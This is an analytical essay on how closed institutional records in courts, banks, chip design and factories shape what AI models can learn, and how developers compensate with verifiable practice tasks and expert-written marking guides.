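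A leading AI developer could easily pay a million dollars in PACER fees, but most university teams could not. Courts can waive the fees for academic researchers, but those researchers then need the court's permission to share the data, so a waiver doesn't help anyone build a public training set. The fees probably affect who can study the courts more than they affect what the strongest models learn.

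State courts are a larger obstacle. They handle the great majority of American cases, including most crime, evictions and divorces, but have no national equivalent of PACER. Each state, and sometimes each county, has its own system. Many let the public look up one case at a time but forbid automated downloads, and some keep older files only on paper. Collecting state records is possible, since the 102,721 cases came from both state and federal courts in 12 states. But a developer who wants national coverage has to deal with a very large number of clerks' offices.

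### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

American judicial opinions are in the public domain, but the most complete collections are commercial. In *The Structural Barriers to AI Lawyers*, Harrington (2026) counts only three companies with close to complete databases of US law: Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw; RELX, which owns Lexis; and Clio, which bought vLex for $1 billion in November 2025. Harrington argues that customers pay more for editors' additions, such as practice guides and headnotes, than for the opinions themselves. A headnote is a short statement of one point of law, linked to the passage of the opinion it comes from.

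Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. It asked to license Westlaw's content, but Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, refused because Ross was a competitor. According to the appeal court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), Ross already had about ten million opinions but needed examples of which passages answer which questions. A contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

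Ross mainly took from Westlaw its editors' judgment, recorded in headnotes, about which words in an opinion settle which point. Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search on the same headnotes. The hospital equivalent would be expert labels on charts that everyone could already read.

On February 11, 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*, this was the first US court decision on whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on September 29, 2026. It found that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because its purpose was very similar to Westlaw's and Ross meant to compete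 directly with Westlaw. Ross has since asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some merit, because Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the language of the opinion, and there may not be many accurate ways to state a legal rule in a sentence or two.

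The decision leaves developers free to train on the opinions themselves. It may not settle much for makers of general chatbots, because it concerned a direct competitor whose product retrieved existing text and wrote nothing new. In April 2026, the same court had been more lenient towards UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes that republished privately written standards. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that UpCodes republished the standards to show what the law is, and that their owner had failed to prove harm to its market.

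### Limits on judgments in France and China

France publishes court judgments, but a 2019 law bans anyone from reusing the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Developers can still train models on what French courts decided. American companies sell law firms products that estimate how a particular judge will rule, but building one for French judges would be a crime. Predicting a judge's rulings is no harder in France than in the United States, so if AI is worse at it in France, the law will be the obvious cause.

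China now publishes fewer of its court judgments. The Supreme People's Court opened a national website for judgments in 2013, and the site grew to well over 100 million documents. Yearly uploads then fell from roughly 19 million in 2020 to about 5 million in 2023. Citing privacy and security among its reasons, the court also planned a fuller database that only court staff could use and opened a public collection of a few thousand selected cases. Researchers had already copied older judgments. One set from 2018, CAIL2018, has more than 2.6 million criminal cases. A model can therefore still learn how Chinese courts used to decide cases, but it probably has much less evidence of how they have applied recent laws.

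### Free collections of opinions

Between 2013 and 2018, Harvard Law School's library scanned about 40 million pages of printed court reports, covering some 6.7 million cases, for its Caselaw Access Project. Ravel Law, a start-up that Lexis's owner later bought, paid for much of the scanning. In return, Harvard restricted bulk downloads for most states and limited ordinary users to 500 full cases a day until 2024. Anyone can now train AI models on the whole collection.

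This is close to a natural experiment, since a contract opened the data on a known date and the law did not get any easier. But the date doesn't match any obvious jump in AI's legal skill. GPT-4 had already passed the American bar exam in early 2023. Developers could also get opinions from CourtListener, a free site run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. The Pile, a public training set from 2020, included many of them. Given the log-linear relation, a second large collection that overlaps with the first should add little.

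CourtListener also offers free copies of some filings that PACER charges for. When someone with the Free Law Project's browser extension buys a filing from PACER, the extension sends a copy to a public archive. People mostly buy filings from cases that interest them, so the archive probably covers famous lawsuits better than routine ones.

The UK's National Archives has published judgments on its Find Case Law site since 2022, and anyone may read and reuse them. Analysing them in bulk by computer, including to train a model, requires a separate licence. The licence is free, but applicants must explain what they plan to do, so the Archives can refuse particular uses without closing the collection.

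### Exams and legal research

Models do very well on legal exams, which rely on published doctrine. In tests that Thomson Reuters ran in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 95.9% of multiple-choice bar exam questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 94.7%.

The results are less impressive when models have to write out their answers. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Indian law exams. The models often matched or beat recent top scorers on objective papers, but when lawyers graded long answers from a Supreme Court exam without knowing who wrote them, no model beat the best human. *LexRubric* (2026) compares Chinese exam questions with requests for legal advice, and most strong models scored higher on the exam questions. General models also beat most legal models, although many of the legal models were older.

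The best test of legal research is *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Vals AI, which also runs the code migration benchmark. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed its 413 questions about US law, spending about four hours on each. The models could search the web and CourtListener, open pages, and search the material they had collected. An answer passed only if it met every criterion the attorneys had set, about nine on average, and every source it cited was genuine. Another model graded the answers, after the researchers had checked its judgments against those of three attorneys.

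Opus 4.8 scored highest of the 13 models, at 42.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 40.0%. Strict marking explains much of the gap between these results and the exam scores. A model that independently met each of nine criteria 91% of the time would meet all nine on only 43% of questions. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 85.4%. Omissions still matter, because a lawyer who overlooks one exception can give the wrong advice. The models came out between February and June 2026, and today's leading models probably do better.

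Without any tools, Opus 4.8 passed only 8.7%. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the strongest models lead because they find and read legal sources rather than remember the law. Public court opinions therefore help models a great deal at the time of use, apart from whatever they contributed to training. Models did poorly on NYU Langone's hospital predictions, by contrast, even though they could read all the relevant notes.

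Scores also varied by area of law, with the models averaging 44.2% on health law and 14.9% on family law. State courts decide most family cases, often without a published opinion and sometimes under seal, so a thin public record could explain the low score. But family law also leaves a lot to the judge's discretion, and the researchers didn't compare how much public material each area has. The pass rate was 20.4% on questions that required reconciling several authorities, some of them in conflict, and 29.9% on the rest. Those authorities are all public, so a lack of access can't explain that gap.

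### What Thomson Reuters gained from its own archive

In August 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) announced its own model, which gives some idea of how useful Westlaw's private material is. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Thomson* that the company started with Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese model anyone can download, and trained it further on 200 billion tokens. About a third of the tokens came from the company's own documents, including case law, practitioner guidance, contracts and news. Another third was synthetic text based on those documents, and the rest was general material to keep the model from forgetting other skills. The company then used preference training and reinforcement learning to improve the model's answers and its use of research tools.

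The average legal score of Thomson Reuters' model rose from 73.3 to 78.4. Training on Westlaw's archive may have helped it catch up, but Opus 4.8 scored 78.3 on the same tests and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 78.1, neither with any known access to the archive for training. Thomson Reuters ran all of these tests and wrote many of them, though its model also improved on six of seven public benchmarks.

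It's hard to tell how much of the five-point gain came from the records. Models first trained on the new mixture of text could beat those that skipped it, even when their later training was the same. This suggests that the mixture helped, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the private documents from that of the general material. The largest gain, from 70.6 to 85.7, was on a benchmark by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which a model works through the documents of a client's matter. Practice at using tools may explain much of that gain.

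The company's archive may be more useful when a model can search it to answer questions. Experts rated over 3,000 conversations with Thomson, which could search the company's legal and news databases, and with OpenAI and Anthropic models that could search the web. The experts didn't know which system had produced which answer. They clearly preferred Thomson on legal questions, while the results on general questions were mixed. The systems also used different models, so the databases may not fully explain the preference. A good database doesn't guarantee reliable answers. Drozdov and colleagues cite a 2025 study of commercial legal research tools, including ones made by Thomson Reuters and Lexis, which found invented or misstated information in answers to 17% to 33% of queries.

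### Settlements, trial tactics and negotiation

There is much less evidence on closed legal work. Legal Research Bench leaves out strategy, advising clients, negotiation and drafting choices with no single correct answer. Its high scores on doctrine therefore can't be compared with scores on negotiation, and the prediction that models should be worse at closed legal work remains mostly untested.

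The closest studies use the parts of settlement that appear in public records. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* classifies cases as losses for the plaintiff (44% of the sample), wins (22%) or settlements (34%). A model trained on these records could learn which cases tend to settle, but seldom for how much, because the amount is usually confidential. It might also miss some settlements, since a case that settled quietly can look in the court's file like one the plaintiff dropped.

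*Learning Dispute Structure for Settlement Prediction in Financial ADR* (2026) studies 10,307 financial disputes handled outside court. In one of its methods, a language model reads both sides' statements and the five most similar past cases with their outcomes, then estimates whether the new case will settle. If this works well, a firm could get useful predictions from its own files without letting anyone train on them. But the model again predicts only whether a case settles, not what the claim is worth.

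Compensation amounts are easier to study where courts publish them. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for predicting what the European Court of Human Rights awards for harm other than financial loss, such as distress. But a judge's award differs from a settlement, which also reflects how much each side fears a trial and how long it can wait.

No study appears to separate the effect of missing data from the effect of having no checkable answer in legal work. A weak result on negotiation would fit both explanations, because the records are private and nobody can say for certain which offer would have been best. Trial tactics are just as hard to grade, but transcripts of many trials are public. If a lack of data is the main problem, models should be better at trial tactics than at negotiation.

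Predicting settlement amounts would be a better test, because the amounts are confidential but each prediction can be checked against an actual figure. Researchers could train a model on past claims and their settlement amounts, then see how much better it predicts new settlements than a general model that reads the same files. If the gap were large, the general model's lack of data would be the likely cause. Insurers are best placed to run this experiment, since they pay many of the settlements and record what each claim cost.

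## Banks, manufacturers and other firms

An insurer that trained a model on its claim files would have little reason to publish the result. The files help it price policies better than its rivals, and the model would help it further. Banks, chipmakers and chemical companies also compete partly through what is in their records. This gives them a reason to refuse AI developers access to those records, and hospitals and courts mostly lack that reason.

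### Why firms turn down money

A firm's know-how is often a trade secret, which US law protects only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A firm can share a secret with an AI developer under a confidentiality agreement, but the output of a model trained on that secret might reveal parts of it to the developer's other customers. There is no reliable way to remove one firm's records from a trained model without retraining it, so the firm can't take them back if its relationship with the developer breaks down.

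The records also contain other people's confidential information, such as a borrower's accounts in a loan file or customers' drawings in a parts maker's files. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that if firms let an AI company store such data, even briefly, they have to tell all their customers about the new data vendor and update their contracts. Many firms must also follow rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material.

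Firms also fear training a future competitor. A bank's lending records show which borrowers it trusted and why. A developer that trains a model on those records can sell the model to rival banks or, in principle, use it to make loans of its own.

Even a willing seller may struggle to agree on a price with a buyer. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for free. Arrow thought buyers might instead pay the average value of past information of the same kind. A bank with unusually good records would then get the same offer as a bank with poor ones, and would have more reason to refuse it.

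Free samples, a common answer to Arrow's paradox, work badly for training data because even a small part of a closed archive can give the developer much of the benefit. The firm could instead let the developer train a trial model on the firm's own computers and take away only the scores. This protects the records, but someone still has to do all the legal and technical work before either side knows whether a sale is worthwhile.

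### A fee that two banks would both refuse

Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, give a formula that helps to show when a firm should refuse a fee. Leaving out firms that take no part in the sharing, it is

$$\text{profit}_i = \frac{P_i^{\,r}}{\sum_j P_j^{\,r}} \times P_i$$

*P* is the quality of a firm's predictions, measured as the chance that a customer who comes to the firm accepts its offer. The fraction is the firm's market share, and *r* is how strongly customers favour the firm with better predictions.

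Suppose two equal banks each have a *P* of 0.8, which would rise to 0.9 if each could learn from the other's records. *r* is 4, and the market would be worth $100 million a year if every customer accepted an offer. An AI developer offers each bank $8 million a year to train on its records, and will sell the resulting model to both. Each bank has already learned what it can from its own records, so the model helps it only if the other bank licenses its records too.

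| This bank's yearly profit | If the other bank refuses | If the other bank licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | $40.0 million | $55.4 million |
| Licenses, before the fee | $30.7 million | $45.0 million |
| Licenses, with the fee | $38.7 million | $53.0 million |

Each bank earns more by refusing to license its data, whatever the other does. Both therefore refuse and make $40 million each, although each would make $53 million if both licensed, even without a fee. The developer would have to pay each bank more than $10.4 million to make licensing the better choice regardless of what the other does.

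Refusal stops being rational if customers are slow to switch. With *r* at 1, licensing costs a bank at most about $2.7 million, well below the $8 million fee. The banks could also avoid the problem by agreeing that neither licence takes effect unless both sign, though competition authorities might object to rival banks negotiating together.

The example covers only the threat from existing rivals. If the bank's main worry is that the developer will become a lender, refusing protects it only while other banks with similar records refuse too.

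### When competitors can pool data

Two recent theoretical papers are about whether competitors could share data directly, without a developer in between. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that there is always a contract that leaves every firm better off than if none of them shared. Total profit is highest when every firm shares all its data, but they consider full sharing highly unlikely in practice because each firm would see its rivals gain from its data.

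Their alternative keeps market shares fixed. The firm with the most data receives everyone's records, and each smaller firm receives just enough to keep the ratio between their predictions unchanged. Suppose the larger of two banks has a *P* of 0.85, the smaller has 0.80, and pooling all the data would give 0.90. The larger bank rises to 0.90 and the smaller to about 0.847, so both profits rise by about 6%. The contract also removes the incentive for a firm to understate how much data it has. When the researchers tested it on data from a hotel recommendation system, sharing helped most when the prediction task was hard and the firms had similar amounts of data.

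An AI company that sells one general model to everyone can't easily follow such a contract, since it would have to give the smaller bank a deliberately worse version. The theory also assumes that all the firms' records come from the same kind of customer, which would be wrong for, say, a farm lender and a bank for start-ups.

*The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies data exchange among groups of firms. Close competitors have the most to gain from pooling data, because they are trying to predict the same things about the same customers. An exchange is stable if no group of firms would do better by leaving and trading data only among themselves. If customers all go to whichever firm predicts best, a stable exchange always exists, though it may include only a few firms and exclude the rest. If customers respond more gradually,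 as in the bank example, there may be no stable exchange. A firm can then gain from a side deal in which it gives away a lot of data for a small improvement, and such deals keep breaking up larger exchanges. A stable exchange is again possible if the members of a group split their revenue equally, but few competitors would accept that.

### The 2026 dispute over company data

PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (December 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information, which found that a major US financial services firm, a large US utility and an enterprise software company had each turned down requests for data. The original article, *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from companies in finance, biotechnology and energy to build superhuman AI in those fields.

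This is direct evidence that some holders refuse, though three refusals don't show how common refusal is. Many American utilities are the only supplier in their area, so they have few customers to lose to a rival, and the bank example suggests that a modest fee should be enough to persuade them. Security or liability may have mattered more to the utility here than competition.

Firms that sell data, by contrast, do supply it to AI developers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) lists LSEG, Daloopa and PitchBook among the suppliers of financial data. These firms earn money whichever AI company wins. But they mainly sell facts about companies and markets, not records such as a bank's reasons for refusing a loan. Supplying data can also mean letting a model look it up rather than train on it.

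A more public argument had begun in June over how long AI companies may keep what customers send them. Many large firms had used models under *zero data retention*, an arrangement in which the AI company deletes prompts and answers after processing them. From June 9, Anthropic required these customers to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of reviewers can in some circumstances, such as after an automated warning.

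Anthropic predicted in its risk report that its data-logging rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). An adviser to companies says in Forlini's *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (2026) that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction".

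Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, soon turned the complaint into a broader theory. In an essay on June 14, he warned that a few models could absorb the expertise of whole industries (IBTimes UK, *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future Where 'A Few Models Eat Everything'*). A second essay, in July, reversed Arrow's paradox, in which a seller has to reveal information to sell it (Raj, 2026, *Satya Nadella coins 'Reverse Information Paradox', flags AI risks*). Nadella argued that a buyer of AI has to reveal know-how to make the AI useful, and so gives up know-how as well as money. He was especially concerned about corrections, since an employee who fixes a model's mistake writes down something the firm may never have recorded.

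Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, made a similar accusation that month and said business customers were privately "livid". Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, notes that both executives' companies sell the solutions they recommend. Microsoft offers private cloud systems that let firms switch between models, and Palantir promises that its product will protect a firm's data from whichever model the firm uses.

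OpenAI took advantage of the anger. On August 19, it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that eligible business customers could keep zero retention. It also previewed a system that looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a short warning, without the text of the requests. On September 1, Anthropic announced a similar system, in which the customer stores the logs in its own cloud account and reviews any warnings itself. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as systemically important. When Fable 5.2 came out in November, the 30-day rule was still the default, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* offered eligible customers zero retention until the new system was ready.

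The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported in September that these companies were already demanding new guarantees or reducing their use of Anthropic's models. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Palantir Restrict Anthropic's Fable Over Data Retention* (2026) added the drug maker Novo Nordisk to the list.

OpenAI says it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in, and Anthropic says it has never done so without explicit permission and never will. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, both companies collect data about how customers use their products but say they don't train on that either. Several security experts told Forlini that the companies might still learn from customers in less direct ways.

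If the denials are true, the retention dispute concerned access to data during use and had little effect on what models can learn. Heavy use of AI in banks would then not make their data available for training. The dispute may still have made access for training harder to get, because a firm that objects to 30 days of storage is unlikely to agree to permanent use of its data in training.

### Chip design

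Chip design is a useful test because much of it looks like programming. Engineers describe a circuit in a hardware language such as Verilog, simulate it, and then use other software to turn it into a physical layout. A chip project's records include code, specifications, bug reports, simulation logs and measurements of the finished chips. They show how engineers found and fixed mistakes, steps that textbooks leave out.

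Little chip design data is public. GitHub has student exercises, hobby projects and some good open processors, but the leading companies don't release the code for their main products. One early research project found only about 50,000 usable Verilog files on GitHub, totaling roughly 300 megabytes. Chip factories also keep their design rules confidential. In 2020 Google and SkyWater, an American chipmaker, published a full set of rules for free use, but for a manufacturing process about two decades old.

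Models do well on short chip design exercises and much worse on realistic ones. In 2024 GPT-4o solved 63% of VerilogEval, a set of 156 small problems, and by early 2026 leading models had nearly solved all of it. In 2025 Nvidia released CVDP, whose 783 problems come from experienced hardware engineers and include debugging and testing as well as writing code. No model at the time solved more than 34% of the code generation problems at the first attempt. ChipBench, from January 2026, uses larger modules made of several connected parts, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 31% of its Verilog tasks. Today's leading models are considerably stronger and probably score higher on both CVDP and ChipBench.

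These results count somewhat against the idea that models master whatever a computer can check. A simulator can test a circuit much as a compiler and tests can check a program, yet models did far worse on circuits than on ordinary software. Missing data is a plausible reason, as with COBOL. But ChipBench also asked for Python programs that simulate the same circuits, and Opus 4.5 scored only about 13%, even though Python has enormous amounts of public code. Knowing too little Verilog can't explain that score. The parts of a circuit all operate at once, and reasoning about their timing may be hard for models, as it is for many programmers.

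In 2023, Nvidia tested the value of its own records by further training Llama 2, an openly available model, on about 24 billion tokens, largely internal design documents and code. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, beat GPT-4 at answering engineers' questions and writing scripts for design tools, and roughly matched it at summarising bugs. GPT-4 was a much stronger general model, so the records evidently helped. But they helped by adding knowledge of how Nvidia works, and a current model that could search the same documents might need no extra training.

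### Factories and process control

A chemical plant or refinery records thousands of sensor readings, often every few seconds, for years. It also keeps control settings, alarms, laboratory tests and operators' notes. Together, these records show what the operators saw, what they changed and how the product turned out.

Researchers have had so little data from real plants that one of their standard tests is a simulation from 1993. Two engineers at Eastman Chemical, in Tennessee, published a computer model of one of the company's processes, but renamed the chemicals A to H and altered the reactions to protect its secrets. The model has 41 measurements, 12 controls and a list of faults to detect. Researchers have used it for three decades, and have optimised their methods for this altered process rather than for a real plant.

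Firms do occasionally release real data. A public dataset from a semiconductor factory covers 1,567 production runs with nearly 600 measurements each, but its owner removed the names of the measurements. A model can learn from it which runs failed, but not what an engineer should do about the failures. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras revealed more in 2019, when it published labelled sensor records of faults in its offshore wells, including more than 1,000 real sequences. Petrobras faces the same competition as other oil companies, so a firm's refusal to share data is partly a choice.

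Tests of language models in this area mostly cover maintaining equipment rather than controlling it. In IBM's AssetOpsBench, a model uses sensor data and work orders for equipment such as industrial chillers to find faults, forecast readings or plan repairs. In results from January 2026, GPT-4.1 scored highest of the models IBM listed, with about 68 out of 100 for planning and 72 for carrying out the plan. IBM considers 85 the minimum for real use. GPT-4.1 was already old by then, and there are no comparable public figures on how well today's best models would run a plant.

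Specialised control systems have done well where the plant's owner took part. In 2016 DeepMind trained models on sensor records from Google's data centres and cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The two companies had the same parent, so no outside institution controlled access to the data. In 2022 an AI system from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, ran part of a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention after being trained in a simulator. A simulator reduces the need for past records, but building one that matches the plant still requires the owner's help.

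Access to one factory's records may also do little to help AI run another. Two plants that make the same product can have different equipment, sensors and working practices, so a model trained on one plant's records could perform poorly at the other. If so, a general model would need records from a great many plants, and one owner's refusal to share records would mostly affect AI's ability to run that owner's plant.

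### Models that firms keep to themselves

Firms can also train models on their own records, and the argument for doing so is strongest where the records include outcomes. PYMNTS's *Banks and FinTechs Are Sitting on the Most Powerful AI Dataset* describes an Nvidia blueprint for a single model, trained on a bank's own transactions, that would handle fraud, credit scoring and risk. The payments company Stripe had already built something like this. In 2025 it reported that a model trained on tens of billions of payments had raised its detection of one kind of fraud against large merchants from 59% to 97%. In this fraud, criminals make many small purchases to find out which stolen card numbers still work. Stripe chose which result to publish, so the average improvement may be much smaller, but nobody without its payment records could have trained the same model.

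Text gives a less lasting advantage. In 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial information, trained a 50-billion-parameter model on data that was about half financial text. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4 answered 76% of one set of questions about company reports correctly, against 43% for Bloomberg's model. This was a weak test of private data, because most of Bloomberg's financial text came from the public web and under 1% of the training data was its own writing. But it shows that a better general model can quickly overtake a specialist one. Most banks now rely on outside models for language tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that BNY was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

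Between 2019 and 2022, ten drug companies trained a shared model without showing each other their data. In the project, called MELLODDY, each company kept its records on its own systems. Together, the records covered more than 21 million molecules and 2.6 billion measurements. The shared model predicted better than those the companies trained alone, most clearly for safety and for how the body processes a drug. Adding more data kept improving the predictions, but with diminishing returns.

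A newer consortium, whose members include AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and Sanofi, works on protein structures. Public archives have relatively few structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, while the companies have thousands. They are using these to improve OpenFold3, an open model similar to DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, and academics will not get access to the improved version. The consortium resembles the exclusive club in Tang and colleagues' theory. The companies probably find it easier to cooperate than banks would because they compete through the drugs they develop, and better predictions of how a molecule binds are only an early step towards a drug.

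Some specialist ability almost certainly exists that public tests don't measure. The amount is hard to judge because firms publish their successes and seldom let anyone check them. In 2021 Google reported that an AI system could arrange the components of a chip at least as well as human engineers, after training on the company's earlier chips. Outside researchers who rebuilt the method got weaker results. Google replied that the researchers had skipped the training on earlier designs, but they couldn't have repeated it exactly because Google had not released those designs.

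## How developers replace data they cannot get

Developers usually look for substitutes when a field's records are closed. They build simulated workplaces, pay professionals to write examples, or have models practise on tasks that a computer can check. Practising on checkable tasks requires few human records, which fits the rival explanation that AI masters these tasks first, whoever holds the records.

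### The verifier's rule

The best-known version of this explanation comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Wei's rule holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. It lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
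2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The score closely tracks how good the solution really is.
5. The score can rank many solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei gives inventing a diet as an example of a task that is hard to check. Anyone can propose one in a sentence, but testing it on a population would take years. Preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, marking a competition maths problem only means comparing two answers, and a thorough set of tests similarly makes a program easier to check.

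As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei also notes, benchmarks that are hard to verify would struggle to become popular. Published scores might look much the same even if models were equally good at tasks that are hard to verify.

### One round of practice

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The developer supplies the question and the answer, 400, but no worked solution. The model makes eight attempts, with some randomness so that they differ. In six of them, it subtracts the 499 even numbers and the 199 multiples of 5 and gets 301, which is too low because the 99 multiples of 10 have been subtracted twice. In the other two, it adds those 99 back and gets 400. A program gives each correct attempt one point and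 the rest nothing.

A common training method then compares each attempt with its group:

$$\text{advantage} = \text{score} - \text{average score of the group}$$

The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training makes the steps of the correct attempts more likely and the steps of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. Over many thousands of problems, the model learns habits that lead to right answers, such as checking for double counting, without anyone writing them down.

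If all eight attempts had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use such tasks, and several wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model therefore needs some ability in a field before it can practise there, and it usually gets that ability from data. General models solved no problems on COBOLCodeBench, so practice there might have given them nothing to learn from.

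### Mathematics

Models have advanced faster in research mathematics than in most office work, even though research mathematics takes people many years of training. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, together with a geometry system, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Few problems had been written in Lean, so DeepMind had a model translate about a million ordinary problems into it. Even faulty translations were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

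On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It is written in 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct on November 21 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Nobody had to license an institution's private records to produce the proof, because mathematicians publish their results.

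Lean also has little public code. In 2025 its main public library had around two million lines, probably close to the size of the COBOL collection that Dau and colleagues assembled. Models still became much better at Lean than at COBOL. AI developers wanted models to learn Lean and could generate almost unlimited practice for it, so automatic checking and effort can apparently make up for a small archive. But models could also draw on centuries of public mathematics written in ordinary language.

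Mathematics is an open field with checkable answers, so both explanations predict that models should do well in it. Their success there therefore can't show which explanation is right. It is much better evidence that difficulty for people doesn't determine the order in which AI masters domains.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, which draws on expert interviews and published research, reports that AI already performed at expert level in mathematics and coding but lagged on tasks that are hard to verify. Its examples include judgments of taste and strategic decisions. The results of strategic decisions can take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to any one action. Companies also keep most records of these decisions private, so a lack of data could help explain why AI lags on them. Most of the experts named a lack of original scientific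 insight as another major weakness, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that this no longer holds in mathematics.

### Experts who write tasks and marking guides

When no program can grade an answer, developers pay professionals to write down what a good one contains. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) follows a former content marketer on a project for Mercor, a large supplier of such data. Hundreds of people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. A model can use such a list to grade thousands of attempts, which makes a task like financial analysis close to checkable.

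Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $130 per person per day and roughly $1.5 billion a year. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as its chief executive announced (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), but most work pays less. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares median advertised rates across hiring platforms on December 4, 2026:

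| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 an hour | $37 an hour |
| Finance and accounting | $180 an hour | $18 an hour |
| Law | $141 an hour | $20 an hour |
| Software and IT | $110 an hour | $30 an hour |

Pay rates vary partly because platforms hire in different countries. The top rates are higher in the three closed or partly closed fields than in software. This could mean that developers need those experts more, but doctors and bankers also earn more than software engineers in their regular jobs.

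A finished task usually costs a developer $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software work, according to Barber and Denain. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that buying the cheapest tasks is a false saving, because the computing power used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, but the argument is sound if its estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task is roughly right.

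Marking guides work less well when experts can't explain their own judgment. In June 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater published results from six tasks in which models had to filter documents as its investment staff would. Leading models were right about half the time with simple instructions and less than 80% of the time with instructions from Bridgewater's experts. Bridgewater then fine-tuned an openly available Chinese model on examples its experts had labelled, and the model reached 84.7% accuracy at about a fourteenth of the running cost. The labels evidently contained something the experts had not put into words. The test covered one firm and only narrow tasks, so the gain might not carry over to harder work.

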